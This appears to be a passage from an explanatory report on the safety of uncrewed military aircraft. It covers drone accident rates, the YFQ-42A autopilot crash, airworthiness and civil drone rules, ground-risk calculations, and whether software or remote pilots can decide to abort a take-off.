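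Some crashes have little to do with whether the pilot is on board. The MQ-9 has one engine, so an engine or propeller failure usually means losing the aircraft. A U.S. Air Force investigation traced one loss to a coupling that failed in flight and disconnected the propeller from the engine. A pilot on board could not have reconnected it. The F-16 also has one engine, while the C-17 has four and can keep flying after losing one.

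The Air Force also takes fewer precautions with drones. On August 31, 2025, an MQ-9 worth $23.6 million crashed after a 19-hour mission, its first since mechanics had replaced the engine, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Accident Investigation*. Task & Purpose, a military news site, noted that Air Force rules require a test flight after an engine change for most crewed aircraft but not for MQ-9s. Investigators found no evidence that the engine change had damaged the wire that caused this crash. Even so, the difference in the rules suggests that part of the gap in accident rates results from a choice to take fewer precautions with drones. An air force that spends less on preventing the loss of uncrewed aircraft should expect to lose more of them, and may be right to accept that.

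Mishap rates also leave out aircraft that an enemy shoots down. By late May 2026 the Air Force had lost 14 aircraft that year, more than its yearly average for the decade, largely because of the war with Iran, while its mishap rate was the lowest of the decade. The Congressional Research Service counted 45 or more Reapers lost or damaged in that war. If most of them were lost, and the fleet still flies about 300,000 hours a year, the war destroyed Reapers at around ten times the 2017 rate of Class A mishaps.

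### Aircraft lost and people harmed

A Class A mishap can be anything from an expensive engine repair to a crash that kills everyone aboard. The C-17 had 18 Class A mishaps from 2021 to 2025, up from four in the previous five years, but none of the 18 destroyed an aircraft or killed anyone. A C-17 engine costs several times the $2.5 million Class A threshold, so a bird strike that ruins one can be a Class A mishap even if the aircraft lands safely.

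Only one C-17 has ever been destroyed in a mishap, a crash that killed four people. The Air Force lost an average of nearly 4.6 MQ-9s a year from 2015 to 2021. Based on the same rough flight hours as before, the MQ-9's Class A rate is up to twice the C-17's, while its rate of destroyed aircraft is about 60 times as high. Yet the C-17 crash probably killed more people than all those MQ-9 losses combined.

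Accident records would be clearer if they gave separate rates for aircraft destroyed, people killed on board, and people killed on the ground or in other aircraft. The rate of deaths on board is always zero for an uncrewed aircraft, but that doesn't show that the aircraft is safe for anyone else. Reapers have mostly flown over war zones and thinly populated land, where a falling aircraft is unlikely to hit anyone and outsiders may not hear about it if it does. Their record therefore can't show how many people the same number of crashes would kill over a city.

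### The YFQ-42A crash

On April 6, 2026, a General Atomics YFQ-42A prototype crashed shortly after taking off from a company-owned airport in the California desert. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *General Atomics CCA Crashes in California, Test Flights Paused* (2026) reported that nobody was hurt. The company stopped flying the type for just over six weeks but continued ground testing.

General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) reports that the aircraft was a total loss and that a safety review attributed the loss to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity". Engineers changed the software, the Air Force accepted the changes, and flights resumed on May 21.

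The autopilot was new and had made only about 43 flights, General Atomics president David Alexander told Aviation Week (Trimble, 2026, *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*). The standard autopilot, which has logged 9.3 million hours, suits drones that turn gently, but a fighter needs one that can turn hard without overstressing the airframe.

The new autopilot uses a method called non-linear inversion, which uses a mathematical model of the aircraft to calculate the control movements that would make it move as intended. The model has to include the aircraft's weight and its centre of gravity, the point where it balances. If the centre of gravity is further back than in the model, the same control movement raises the nose more than expected. If the aircraft is 10% heavier than in the model, the speed below which its wings can no longer hold it up is about 5%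 higher. General Atomics did not announce how large the error was or in which direction.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) points out that the autopilot is part of the flight software, not the mission software. The crash is therefore not evidence that AI makes bad tactical decisions. It does show that separating the two kinds of software does not help when the fault is in the flight software, because mission software cannot carry out a plan if the autopilot cannot keep the aircraft in the air.

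A software fault affects every aircraft in the fleet, as does a trick that fools the software, so one crash is a reason to ground them all. But engineers can correct the fault once and install the correction on the whole fleet, whereas an air force has to retrain pilots one at a time.

During the pause, the Air Force kept flying Anduril's YFQ-44A, which has different flight software. Buying two designs protected the programme. The Air Force could lose some of that protection if it puts the same mission software on both aircraft, because a serious fault in that software might ground both.

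Crewed aircraft can also share faults. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. Regulators around the world grounded the type. The day before the first crash, a different crew had the same problem in the same aircraft, switched off the system that was moving the nose and landed safely. Differences between pilots can therefore prevent a crash, but they are an unreliable defence against a shared fault.

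One crash in about 43 flights is also too little data for a useful accident rate. The true chance of a crash on each flight could be anywhere from less than 0.1% to about 12%, and engineers have since changed the software. The crash also doesn't show whether a pilot on board would have saved the aircraft. In a modern fighter, the pilot's commands pass through flight-control software too. The first prototype of Sweden's Gripen fighter crashed on its sixth flight in 1989 because of a fault in its flight-control software, with a test pilot at the controls.

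Colonel Helfrich, the programme's manager, called the episode "failing forward". Helfrich has an interest in presenting it well, but the argument, though limited, is sound. An air force can test a risky new autopilot more freely when a mistake means losing only an aircraft and six weeks.

### What pilots prevent

Investigators may spend years on a crash caused by pilot error, but when a pilot notices a problem and deals with it, the flight lands and usually nobody records what happened. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA study by Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), compares this to a problem from the Second World War. Analysts plotted the bullet holes in bombers that had returned and wanted to put armour where the holes were. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that the armour should go where there were no holes, because aircraft hit in those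 places had not come back. Accident investigators have the opposite gap in their data, because they rarely see the flights that someone saved.

Holbrook and colleagues interviewed airline pilots and control-tower staff, who often did not think such actions worth reporting because they saw adapting to a disturbance as part of the job. The researchers also found traces of these actions in flight data. One crew avoided being too fast at 1,000 feet by resetting the selected speed early enough, and another did so by descending more slowly. The data show what the crews did but not why, so researchers still have to ask them.

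In a later presentation, Holbrook and Null, in *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error*, tried to show the scale of what is missing. They used observations of normal airline flights, which found that pilots manage an aircraft malfunction on 20% of them. They combined this with an estimate that human error plays a part in up to 80% of accidents. ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), from the North American pilots' union, turns the same figures into a ratio. Between 2007 and 2016, airline jets made about 629,000 successful flights for every accident, so:

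(0.20 × 629,000) ÷ 0.80 ≈ 157,000

ALPA concluded that pilots "intervened to keep flights safe" 157,000 times for every accident to which human error contributed. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion goes too far because most malfunctions would not have caused an accident even if the crew had done nothing. A malfunction can be as minor as a failed display with a working spare next to it.

Whether pilots prevented more accidents than they helped to cause depends on how many malfunctions would have led to an accident without the crew's action. The figures imply about 48.8 million flights with a malfunction and 310 accidents involving human error over the ten years. If the crew prevented an accident on one in 1,000 of those flights, pilots prevented about 48,800 accidents, or 157 for each one that they helped to cause. If the share was one in 157,000, they prevented as many as they helped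 to cause. Nobody knows the true share. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit organisation, described a report on smaller airline crews which acknowledged that there were no data on how often pilots' actions prevent accidents, only anecdotes suggesting that pilots often cope with failures.

The 20% figure may also understate pilots' contribution, because it leaves out cases where a pilot avoids a problem without any malfunction, such as by slowing down early. Some rescues are also recorded as accidents. In January 2009 an Airbus A320 hit a flock of geese after leaving New York and lost thrust in both engines. Its captain landed it on the Hudson River and all 155 people aboard survived, but it appears in the statistics as a destroyed aircraft.

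Even a perfect count of flights saved by pilots would not settle whether to remove them, because software might have saved some of those flights too. On the F-16, automatic ground-collision avoidance has already saved pilots who lost consciousness. Holbrook and Null ignore such cases when they call people the "only demonstrated reliable source of safety-producing behavior". They argue more modestly, and convincingly, that a designer who replaces the crew without knowing everything it does may leave out something important.

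### What pilots cause

Wilson (2016) acknowledges in *Inadvertent Errors* that pilots' actions have historically caused most aircraft accidents, and attributes most of these errors to ordinary limits on perception, attention, memory and decision-making. Deliberate crashes are very rare. Suicide accounted for less than 0.3% of 2,758 fatal civil accidents in the United States over ten years, and none was an airline flight. The only C-17 to be destroyed is a typical example of crew error. Its pilot was practising for an air show in Alaska in 2010 and turned so steeply that the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings lost most of their lift.

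Estimates of the human share of accidents run as high as 90%, but that share can rise without pilots getting worse. Suppose crews cause 60 of 100 accidents and mechanical failures cause the other 40. If better engineering prevents 30 of the mechanical ones, the crews' share rises from 60% to 86%. The Flight Safety Foundation warns that "pilot error" is too simple a label when the crew misunderstood what the automation was doing, or the automation did something unexpected.

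Air France Flight 447 is the best-known case of this. On June 1, 2009, the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at night, with the captain resting and two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. Without reliable speed readings, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight-control software dropped the protection that normally prevents a stall.

The aircraft was still flying normally at that point. The pilots needed only to hold the nose and engine power roughly steady until the readings recovered, which took about a minute. Instead, one of them pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, and he kept pulling back for most of the way down. The two control sticks were not linked, so his colleague could not feel what he was doing. The captain returned after about a minute and a half but did not work out the problem in time. All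 228 people aboard died a little over four minutes after the autopilot switched off.

The stall warning probably added to the confusion. It stopped when the measured speed became very low, because the system rejected the readings as invalid. When the pilot briefly lowered the nose, which was the right response, the speed rose and the warning started again.

This accident is evidence for both sides of the argument about crews. Two trained pilots lost an aircraft that software would probably have saved by holding the nose and power steady. But crews on other flights had lost their speed readings in the same way and kept control, and those flights are little known outside the industry. "Ironies of Automation" (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes part of the problem. If automation does all the routine flying, pilots get little practice and then have to take over when conditions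 are at their worst.

The A330's designers could let the autopilot switch itself off because there were pilots to take over. On an aircraft with nobody aboard, and perhaps no working link to the ground, the software has to keep flying with whatever sensor readings it still has.

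## Airworthiness standards for aircraft with nobody on board

An aircraft is airworthy if an authority has accepted that its design is safe enough to fly in stated conditions. The people who wrote airworthiness rules assumed a crew would be on board. They wanted to protect the crew and also relied on it to cope when equipment failed. An aircraft with nobody on board can still hit people on the ground or collide with another aircraft, so authorities have to work out which old rules still serve a purpose and what should replace the rest.

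### How rare a failure must be

The worse the outcome of a failure, the rarer the manufacturer has to make it. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which is guidance for makers of airliners, gives these limits:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Passengers in distress, perhaps with injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
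| Hazardous | A few people other than the pilots seriously hurt or killed | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The limit of one in a billion applies separately to each "failure condition", such as the loss of all hydraulic power. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the limit comes from a goal of less than one accident from system failures per 10 million flight hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each can account for a hundredth of that rate.

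The rule makes any particular disaster unlikely, but it doesn't rule out disasters altogether. If 1,000 airliners of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, they fly 75 million hours in total. Over that time, a failure condition exactly at the limit would have about a 7% chance of ever happening. If all 100 failure conditions were at the limit, the fleet would have seven or eight such accidents.

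Manufacturers must also show that no single failure would be catastrophic. They have to assume that any one part can fail, however reliable it is, which is why airliners have several hydraulic systems and at least two engines.

These probabilities apply to equipment that breaks, whereas a software mistake is there from the start and causes trouble whenever the right conditions occur. Complex software has too many possible states for engineers to test them all, so the FAA relies on them to specify, write and check it carefully, and expects more care where the consequences of a mistake would be worse. The autopilot miscalculation that destroyed the YFQ-42A seems to have been a mistake of this kind.

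The FAA also lets manufacturers assume that pilots will respond correctly to a warning, provided they will recognise it and can respond without being overloaded. The FAA does not consider it feasible to put a probability on crew error. A fault that pilots can handle may therefore count as minor on an airliner. On an uncrewed aircraft, software or a remote operator has to handle the fault, and the software, the operator's equipment and the link can also fail. As a result, an uncrewed aircraft may need more reliable equipment than a crewed one to meet the same limits.

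### What "catastrophic" means when nobody is on board

The definition of a catastrophe for airliners depends on deaths, and nearly everyone at risk is on board. The FAA's guidance on people outside the aircraft mainly concerns ground crew working next to it. More guidance is hardly needed, because airliners crash so rarely that they rarely hit people on the ground.

If the definition is applied literally to an aircraft with nobody on board, the severity of a failure depends on where the wreckage lands, which the designer cannot know. NATO's *STANAG 4671*, a standard for uncrewed fixed-wing aircraft weighing between 150 kilograms and 20 tonnes, deals with this by classing failures according to whether anyone still has control. Its first edition classed a failure as catastrophic if it could lead to uncontrolled flight or an uncontrolled crash that might kill someone. A failure that led to a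 forced landing or a deliberate crash was classed one step lower if it was unlikely to kill anyone, even if the aircraft was destroyed.

That edition's guidance allowed each catastrophic failure condition a probability of up to one in a million per flight hour, 1,000 times the airliner limit. The FAA has also accepted this figure for the simplest crewed aeroplanes, which have one piston engine and carry few people.

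The US military's general standard for system safety, MIL-STD-882, also covers financial loss. Its 2012 edition classes an outcome as catastrophic if it involves a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. Losing a $30 million CCA in an empty desert is therefore "catastrophic", and so is a crash that kills a family. An official deciding where the aircraft may fly needs to know which kind of outcome the engineers mean.

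### What the military standards keep, drop and add

The main American reference is MIL-HDBK-516C, the Department of Defense's *Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2014). It covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft, including helicopters. Each programme selects the criteria that apply to its aircraft, and these become the aircraft's "certification basis". The *USAF Airworthiness Certification Library*, a list of current documents from the American consultancy Dayton Aerospace, includes a ninth set of changes to the handbook from November 2024.

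NATO based its airworthiness standard for uncrewed aircraft on civil rules for small crewed aeroplanes. The first edition was meant to match those rules "as closely as practicable" and add requirements specific to uncrewed aircraft. The current version is *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Airworthiness Requirements (USAR)* (2019).

The two documents differ in form, but they change the crewed requirements in much the same way:

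| Requirement | What happens to it on an uncrewed aircraft |
|---|---|
| Strong structure, reliable engine, safe electrical system | Stays |
| Software | Stays, and matters more because no pilot can take over on board |
| Ejection seats, oxygen, cabin evacuation | Goes |
| Cockpit displays and controls | Moves to the control station |
| Pilot's response to a failure | Software or a remote operator replaces it |
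| Data link | New: engineers assess delay, errors and interruptions |
| Lost link and flight termination | New: the aircraft needs a planned response and a safe way to end the flight |

The U.S. Air Force's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Airworthiness (AW)* (2020), a bulletin for its own programmes, counts the control station as part of the system under assessment. It excludes the communication satellites, but engineers must allow for the delays and errors they introduce. This division is practical because an air force can redesign its own control station but may have to rent capacity on somebody else's satellite.

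NATO's standard has chapters on the link and the control station. It also requires an emergency way to recover the aircraft or end its flight, protected against accidental activation. The first edition did not cover collision avoidance, weapons release, or flight that the operator could not predict. A CCA must avoid collisions and release weapons, and depending on how its mission software behaves, it may also fly in ways its operator cannot predict. Compliance with that edition would have shown that a CCA was soundly built, but little about how safely it would behave in combat.

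Neither document specifies how safe an aircraft must be. The U.S. Air Force pointed out that an earlier edition of its handbook did not "dictate a level of safety". Engineers identify the criteria an aircraft fails to meet, estimate the resulting risk, and ask a senior official to accept it. Two aircraft can go through the same process and end up with very different levels of risk.

This helps to explain why military authorities seem to disagree about whether uncrewed aircraft should meet the same standards as crewed ones. DASA, Australia's military aviation regulator, considers its essential safety requirements for crewed aircraft design equally applicable to uncrewed aircraft that follow the third edition of NATO's standard. A manual from the US Navy's aviation command (NAVAIR, 2016) allows uncrewed aircraft "a higher probability of catastrophic failure". An authority could hold both positions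 by assessing the same aspects of safety in every aircraft but accepting a higher risk of failure in uncrewed ones.

### How a CCA gets permission to fly

The U.S. Air Force's current policy, *Airworthiness* (2025), requires every aircraft, crewed or uncrewed, to be assessed and approved before its first flight for the service. If there is no time for this, a commander may still carry out a mission but must take sensible steps to reduce the risk.

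The approval can be a Military Type Certificate, for an established design, or a Military Flight Release, for a test aircraft or other limited use. The 2020 bulletin allowed a simpler assessment for uncrewed aircraft of up to 1,320 pounds (600 kilograms). The *SUAS Airworthiness Assessment Template* for this assessment covers how the operator could lose control, the safeguards, the aircraft's record and the remaining risk. A heavier aircraft could use the simpler assessment only for test flights, and only if it cost less than $1 million to replace. CCAs are far above both limits, so they need the standard process.

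The bulletin excluded weapons designed not to return, so a cruise missile needed no approval under it. A CCA did need approval, even if a commander was willing to lose it. This is reasonable because a CCA makes many peacetime flights near its own base, while a missile usually makes one flight, towards an enemy.

The U.S. Air Force's *Department of the Air Force Guidance Memorandum* (2024) simplified the process for risky new designs by replacing several formal decisions to accept high risks with one before the first flight. Engineers continue to assess the aircraft during testing, but their work is supposed to "inform, rather than interrupt, the test campaign". The Air Force named the T-7 trainer and the MQ-9B drone as early users of this approach. It reissued its airworthiness instruction in June 2025.

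Officials save time by accepting an aircraft's risks only once, but they then make that decision when they know least about it. Choosing where to fly a prototype can protect people before anyone knows how reliable it is. When the YFQ-42A crashed during testing, it came down in the desert and nobody was hurt.

The Air Force has used the same protection in other tests. In February 2026, an Anduril CCA's flight software took it to test airspace at Eglin, in Florida, before mission software took control (Aerospace America, *Air Force Pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft From Concept to Combat Readiness*). Later that year, a YFQ-42A fired its first missile in secluded airspace over the Mojave Desert (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). The U.S. Air Force promised the "same detailed approach" as in every other aircraft programme for the tests that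 led up to firing weapons (*Collaborative Combat Aircraft program progresses through deliberate weapons integration testing*).

Flying over empty land does not protect people in nearby aircraft. By September 2026, the General Atomics CCA was flying with crewed fighters (Trevithick, 2026, *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*). A fault that destroys a CCA would hurt nobody if the aircraft were flying alone, but it could kill the pilot of a fighter flying beside it.

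Software trained by machine learning is especially hard to approve because engineers cannot check each rule it follows. The Military Aviation Authority (2025), the British military regulator, expects "significant certification challenges" for safety-related software that adapts while in use. For machine-learned software, it describes adding conventional safety monitors that limit what the whole system can do. A CCA's flight software could act as such a monitor by refusing any command from the mission software that would overstress the aircraft or take it outside its permitted area. The authorities would then need much less proof of the mission software's judgement to establish that the aircraft is safe to fly.

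### The risk to people below

A simple formula estimates how many people on the ground an aircraft will hit:

Expected people struck per flight hour = crash rate × crash area × population density

In this worked example, an uncrewed aircraft crashes once in 100,000 flight hours. Each crash affects 1,000 square metres (0.001 square kilometres), and the population density below is 100 people per square kilometre.

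0.00001 × 0.001 × 100 = 0.000001

The aircraft would be expected to strike one person per million flight hours. The table shows the same aircraft over other places, and how often it could crash without exceeding that figure:

| Place | People per square kilometre | Expected people struck per million flight hours | Crash rate that would keep this at one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 1 | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 hours |
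| Worked example | 100 | 1 | 1 in 100,000 hours |
| City | 10,000 | 100 | 1 in 10 million hours |

A fleet of these aircraft flying 100,000 hours a year would, on average, strike ten people a year over the city and one person every 1,000 years over the desert. Better engineering could save many lives over the city but almost none over the desert.

Most flights pass over more than one kind of place. If the aircraft spends 99% of its time over the desert and 1% over the city, it would strike an expected total of about 1.01 people per million hours, 1.00 of them in the city. A short stretch near an airfield can pose more risk to people on the ground than the rest of the flight, particularly because many accidents happen during take-off and landing, so moving the departure route may protect more people than making the engine more reliable.

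The formula doesn't account for the fact that being struck doesn't always mean being killed, or that a roof may protect people from a light drone but not from a jet. Its average also doesn't show how bad a single crash can be, as when the freighter hit the flats in Amsterdam. And it counts only people on the ground, so a collision with an airliner needs a separate calculation.

### Civil rules

Civil regulators increasingly approve particular operations instead of asking only whether the aircraft is safe in general. The European Union sorts drone flights into three categories by risk. Low-risk flights by small drones that stay within the pilot's sight fall into the "open" category and need no prior authorisation. The riskiest flights, such as those with passengers, fall into the "certified" category and need an approved aircraft, much as in crewed aviation. Most other flights fall into the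 "specific" category, in which the operator must assess the risk and apply for permission.

The usual method for this is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), written by a group of national regulators called JARUS. The operator first works out the ground risk from the drone's size, its speed and the population below. Measures such as a parachute can reduce this risk. The operator then works out the risk of meeting another aircraft, and the two results together determine which of six assurance levels applies. Higher levels require stronger evidence about the drone's design, its maintenance and the training of its crew. EASA adopted version 2.5 of the method in 2025. Its target is no more than one death on the ground per million flight hours, which matches the number in the worked example if everyone struck dies.

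The United States does not yet have comparable rules for routine flights beyond the operator's sight. Its existing rules for drones under 55 pounds generally require the operator to keep the aircraft in view, unless the FAA grants a waiver. The FAA proposed new rules, called Part 108, in August 2025. They would cover drones of up to 1,320 pounds and let manufacturers declare that a design meets accepted standards instead of obtaining a conventional type certificate.

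The law gave the FAA until December 7, 2026 to finish Part 108. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the agency had not finished by December 3 and that a White House office had been reviewing the text since July. One dispute is over right of way. The proposal would sometimes require a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position to yield to a drone, with exceptions near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most crowded areas. A pilot may struggle to see a small drone in time to avoid it, so the rule would work only if crewed aircraft carried the broadcasting equipment. The FAA reopened public comments on this part of the proposal in January 2026.

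ICAO's new standards cover remotely piloted aircraft on international flights, and were due to apply from November 26, 2026. They have three main parts:

- **The aircraft and its control station.** Standards adopted in 2021 are the basis for issuing certificates, according to Freight News.
- **The link.** An ITU document describes the radio frequencies and the security requirements, which include checks that a command is genuine and is not a recording of an old one.
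- **The operator.** Uniting Aviation's *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems* explains that the operator will need a certificate, as an airline does.

Countries still have to put these standards into their own law. The Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Operation of Aircraft* (2025) was an early national version. The standards are written for aircraft with a remote pilot, so they do not authorise an aircraft that flies with no pilot at all. They also do not govern military aircraft. The treaty that created ICAO lets each country write the rules for its military aircraft, but requires it to do so with "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft.

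### Should the standards be equal?

Standards vary among crewed aircraft. An airliner has to meet a limit 1,000 times stricter than a small piston aeroplane does, mostly because it carries more people. If the number of people at risk justifies that difference, it also justifies easier rules for an aircraft that carries nobody, but only where those rules protect the people on board.

People on the ground have a strong claim to the same protection whether or not anyone is on board the aircraft. They did not agree to the risk, may gain nothing from the flight, and suffer the same harm if an empty aircraft hits them. Airliner passengers have the same claim when an uncrewed jet crosses their path. Military aircraft also fly outside test ranges. Crews train from bases near towns, and the worked example shows how much the few minutes flown near those towns can matter.

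The case for lighter rules is strongest in combat. Suppose an enemy has a 10% chance of shooting down a CCA on a five-hour mission. At one crash per 100,000 hours, the chance of losing it to a fault is 0.005%, which is 2,000 times lower. Adding a second engine or a third computer to reduce that fault rate would hardly change how many aircraft return. The same money might buy more aircraft, and a long approval process could leave troops without any in the meantime.

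Governments are under pressure to move quickly. The Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025) ordered "low-cost, expendable drones" for every squad by the end of 2026. Australia changed its military rules in July 2026 because, according to DASA, its controls on uncrewed aircraft were not supporting investment and "speed to capability". But DASA's *Notice of Proposed Amendment for DASR Change Proposal 2024-003* (2025) had also called the existing regulation insufficient. Rules can cause delays and still miss important dangers, so removing some of them does not necessarily reduce protection.

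Expendable aircraft range from a squad's drone, which may weigh less than a bag of shopping, to a fuelled CCA, which weighs more than two tonnes. Hostile airspace is often above towns full of civilians, and the formula is the same whatever their nationality. Military necessity may justify a greater risk to them, but an air force should still count them when it assesses that risk.

The fairest version of "equal standards" would limit the risk to people outside the aircraft and let the design requirements vary. Regulators could then let a CCA with one engine and a short test record fly over a desert, but require much better evidence before the same aircraft flew over a city. They would have to set a separate limit on the risk to other aircraft, which should be as strict as the limit for a crewed jet.

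This arrangement depends on the aircraft staying where it has permission to fly. Suppose an air force accepts one crash per 1,000 hours because the aircraft flies only over the desert. If one crash in 100 happens after the aircraft strays over a city, those crashes would be expected to strike 100 people per million hours, 100 times the limit in the worked example. The aircraft would meet that limit only if no more than one crash in 10,000 happened over the city. A less reliable aircraft therefore needs a more reliable way to turn back or end its flight.

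## Aborting a take-off, a landing or a flight

An aircraft permitted to fly only over desert needs a reliable way to turn back or come down before it reaches a town. On a crewed aircraft, the pilots are responsible for this. They also decide whether to abort a take-off or landing, sometimes with less than two seconds to act. On an uncrewed aircraft, software has to make the fastest of these decisions because a remote pilot's command would arrive too late.

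### Stopping on the runway

As an aircraft speeds up for take-off, it needs more runway to stop and has less of it left. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes the official definition of V1, which is both the highest speed at which the pilot can take the first action to stop and still stay within the available distance, and the lowest speed at which the aircraft can lose an engine and still take off safely. V1 depends on the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather.

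The FAA's *Pilot Guide to Takeoff Safety* considers "decision speed" a misleading name for V1, because a pilot who only starts deciding at V1 will start braking too late. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 25.107* (2013), V1 has to allow for the speed the aircraft gains between an engine failure and the pilot's first action. Manufacturers must assume that interval lasts at least one second.

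LegalFix's *§ 25.109* reproduces the American rule for the stopping distance on a dry runway. The manufacturer adds up the distances the aircraft covers before the engine fails, from then until it reaches its highest speed, and while braking to a halt. It then adds two seconds of travel at V1, which is 144 metres at 140 knots. The FAA explains that this margin gives an average pilot time to brake, cut the thrust and raise the panels that press the aircraft onto its wheels, but no extra time to think. A lightly loaded aircraft on a long runway has spare runway beyond this distance, but one at the maximum weight for its runway has almost none.

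Airlines therefore accept fewer reasons to stop as the speed rises. Their policies differ in detail, but van Es (2010), in *Rejecting a Takeoff After V1…Why Does It (Still) Happen?*, describes the usual pattern:

| Speed | What justifies stopping |
|---|---|
| Up to about 80 or 100 knots | Any fault or warning |
| From there to V1 | An engine failure, or anything that affects safe handling |
| Above V1 | Only good reason to think the aircraft is unsafe to fly |

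The threshold for aborting a take-off rises with speed. A false abort at 40 knots wastes a few minutes and wears the brakes a little, but near V1 it may send the aircraft off the end of the runway. For this reason, most modern airliners suppress minor warnings from about 80 knots until they have climbed to 1,500 feet.

### How often crews get it wrong

By the end of 2003, Western-built jets had made about 430 million take-offs, and the FAA estimated that crews had rejected 143,000 of them. In 97 of these rejections, the aircraft ran off the end of the runway in an accident or serious incident, and the accidents killed more than 400 people. According to an ICAO training presentation, only 2% of rejected take-offs begin above 120 knots, but these account for most overruns. If all 97 overruns followed such high-speed rejections, about one high-speed rejection in 30 ended in an overrun, compared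 with about one in 1,500 of all rejections.

In 55% of the overruns, the crew began to stop after V1. In about 52% of the overruns, the aircraft could have continued, so stopping was probably a false abort. One crew stopped because the co-pilot's side window came open at four knots above V1, and the aircraft hit a blast fence and caught fire.

Van Es studied 135 accidents and serious incidents from 1980 to 2008 in which the crew began to stop after V1. In 90% of them the aircraft could not stop on the runway. The decision to stop was wrong in 51% of the cases up to 1993, when the industry published a training package on the subject, and in 44% afterwards.

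The 90% figure overstates the danger of a late stop, because a late stop that ended safely might not have counted as a serious incident. At Gatwick on June 28, 2024, an airliner rejected its take-off above V1 and stopped with about 700 metres to spare. Masson relays in *Any rejected takeoff from above V1 is a potential overrun* that the first officer heard the automatic "V1" call and pulled back the thrust levers instead of moving a hand to the control column, but could not say why. Software does not make this kind of slip, though it has faults of its own.

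Missed aborts are much harder to find in the records. The FAA found almost no airline flights in which the crew continued the take-off and the aircraft then proved unable to fly. Concorde's crash near Paris in July 2000, which killed 113 people, does not count as a missed abort, because the aircraft had already passed V1 when a tyre burst and started a fire, and it could not have stopped on the runway.

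Stopping after V1 is occasionally right. *Exception to the Rule* (Lacagnina, 2019) describes a crew that correctly rejected a take-off several seconds after V1 because the nose did not rise when the pilot pulled back. Such cases are rare enough that "continue after V1" is a good default, but software that always followed it would have kept accelerating this aircraft even though it could not fly.

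### Why a remote pilot is too slow

A remote pilot has to see the problem and send a command back. If the link uses a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, the picture and the command each have to travel up and down again. That is about 144,000 kilometres, or half a second at the speed of light. Processing the video and the commands takes longer still. Suppose the total delay is 1.5 seconds. At 140 knots, or 72 metres per second, the aircraft covers:

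72 × 1.5 = 108 metres

That would use up three quarters of the two-second margin, and the aircraft would still be accelerating. The FAA gives a typical rate of 3 to 6 knots per second. At 4.5 knots per second, the aircraft gains almost 7 knots during the delay. If it then brakes at 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 85 metres more to stop than from 140 knots. Including the distance travelled during the delay, it needs nearly 200 metres more runway. If the runway were just long enough to stop without the delay, the aircraft would leave the end at about 67 knots.

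The remote pilot's reaction time adds to this. Van Es cites a 1970 Qantas simulator study in which an engine failed without warning just before V1. In 35% of cases, the pilot took more than two seconds to act after somebody called out the problem. In a later experiment, pilots reacted more slowly as they got close to V1, when they had the least time to spare.

For years the US Air Force dealt with link delay by having a crew near the runway fly each Reaper's take-off and landing over a direct radio link, while a distant crew flew the rest of the mission. This removed most of the transmission delay but did not shorten the pilot's reaction time. A better arrangement would let the remote pilot abort the take-off at low speed, for example if a vehicle strays onto the runway, and leave aborts near V1 to onboard software.

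### What software would have to recognise

Engine failure is the easiest case for software, which can compare thrust, speed and V1 many times a second and start braking at once. But only about a fifth of the 97 overruns began with an engine problem or warning. Others began with burst tyres, bird strikes, vibration or loading errors, and van Es found that pilots struggled to tell which of these made an aircraft unsafe to fly. One captain rejected a take-off from Frankfurt because the aircraft was shaking more violently than he had ever experienced, which turned out to come from a burst tyre.

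An uncrewed aircraft can measure some of what a pilot has to guess. If it accelerates more slowly than it should for its thrust and entered weight, something is wrong with the brakes, the engine or the weight entered. This check might catch some errors of the kind that destroyed the YFQ-42A, though a centre-of-gravity error may not show until the nose lifts.

Software could also improve on V1. The FAA advises pilots to treat V1 as a limit however much runway seems to remain, because they have no time to work out a new limit during the take-off. Software can recalculate the limit continuously, so on a long runway it could safely stop the aircraft from a speed above V1, when a human crew should continue.

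In December 2019, as part of Airbus's automatic take-off project, ATTOL, an A350 took off by itself eight times at Toulouse, using cameras and image recognition to follow the centre line. Two pilots in the cockpit set the take-off thrust and then monitored the aircraft while it steered and lifted its own nose. The tests showed that software can carry out a normal take-off, which is easier than deciding whether to reject one. Airbus did not announce a test in which the software had to make that decision with an ambiguous fault close to V1.

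### Breaking off a landing

A pilot who doubts that a landing will be safe can go around, which means climbing away to try again or divert. Airlines set limits on speed, height and alignment during the approach, and expect crews outside those limits to go around. The Flight Safety Foundation has estimated that crews do so only about 3% of the time. Nearly all of the other approaches end without harm, so either the limits are stricter than they need to be or crews are accepting a small risk too often. Software would follow whatever limits its designers gave it, so they would have to decide whether the current ones are too strict.

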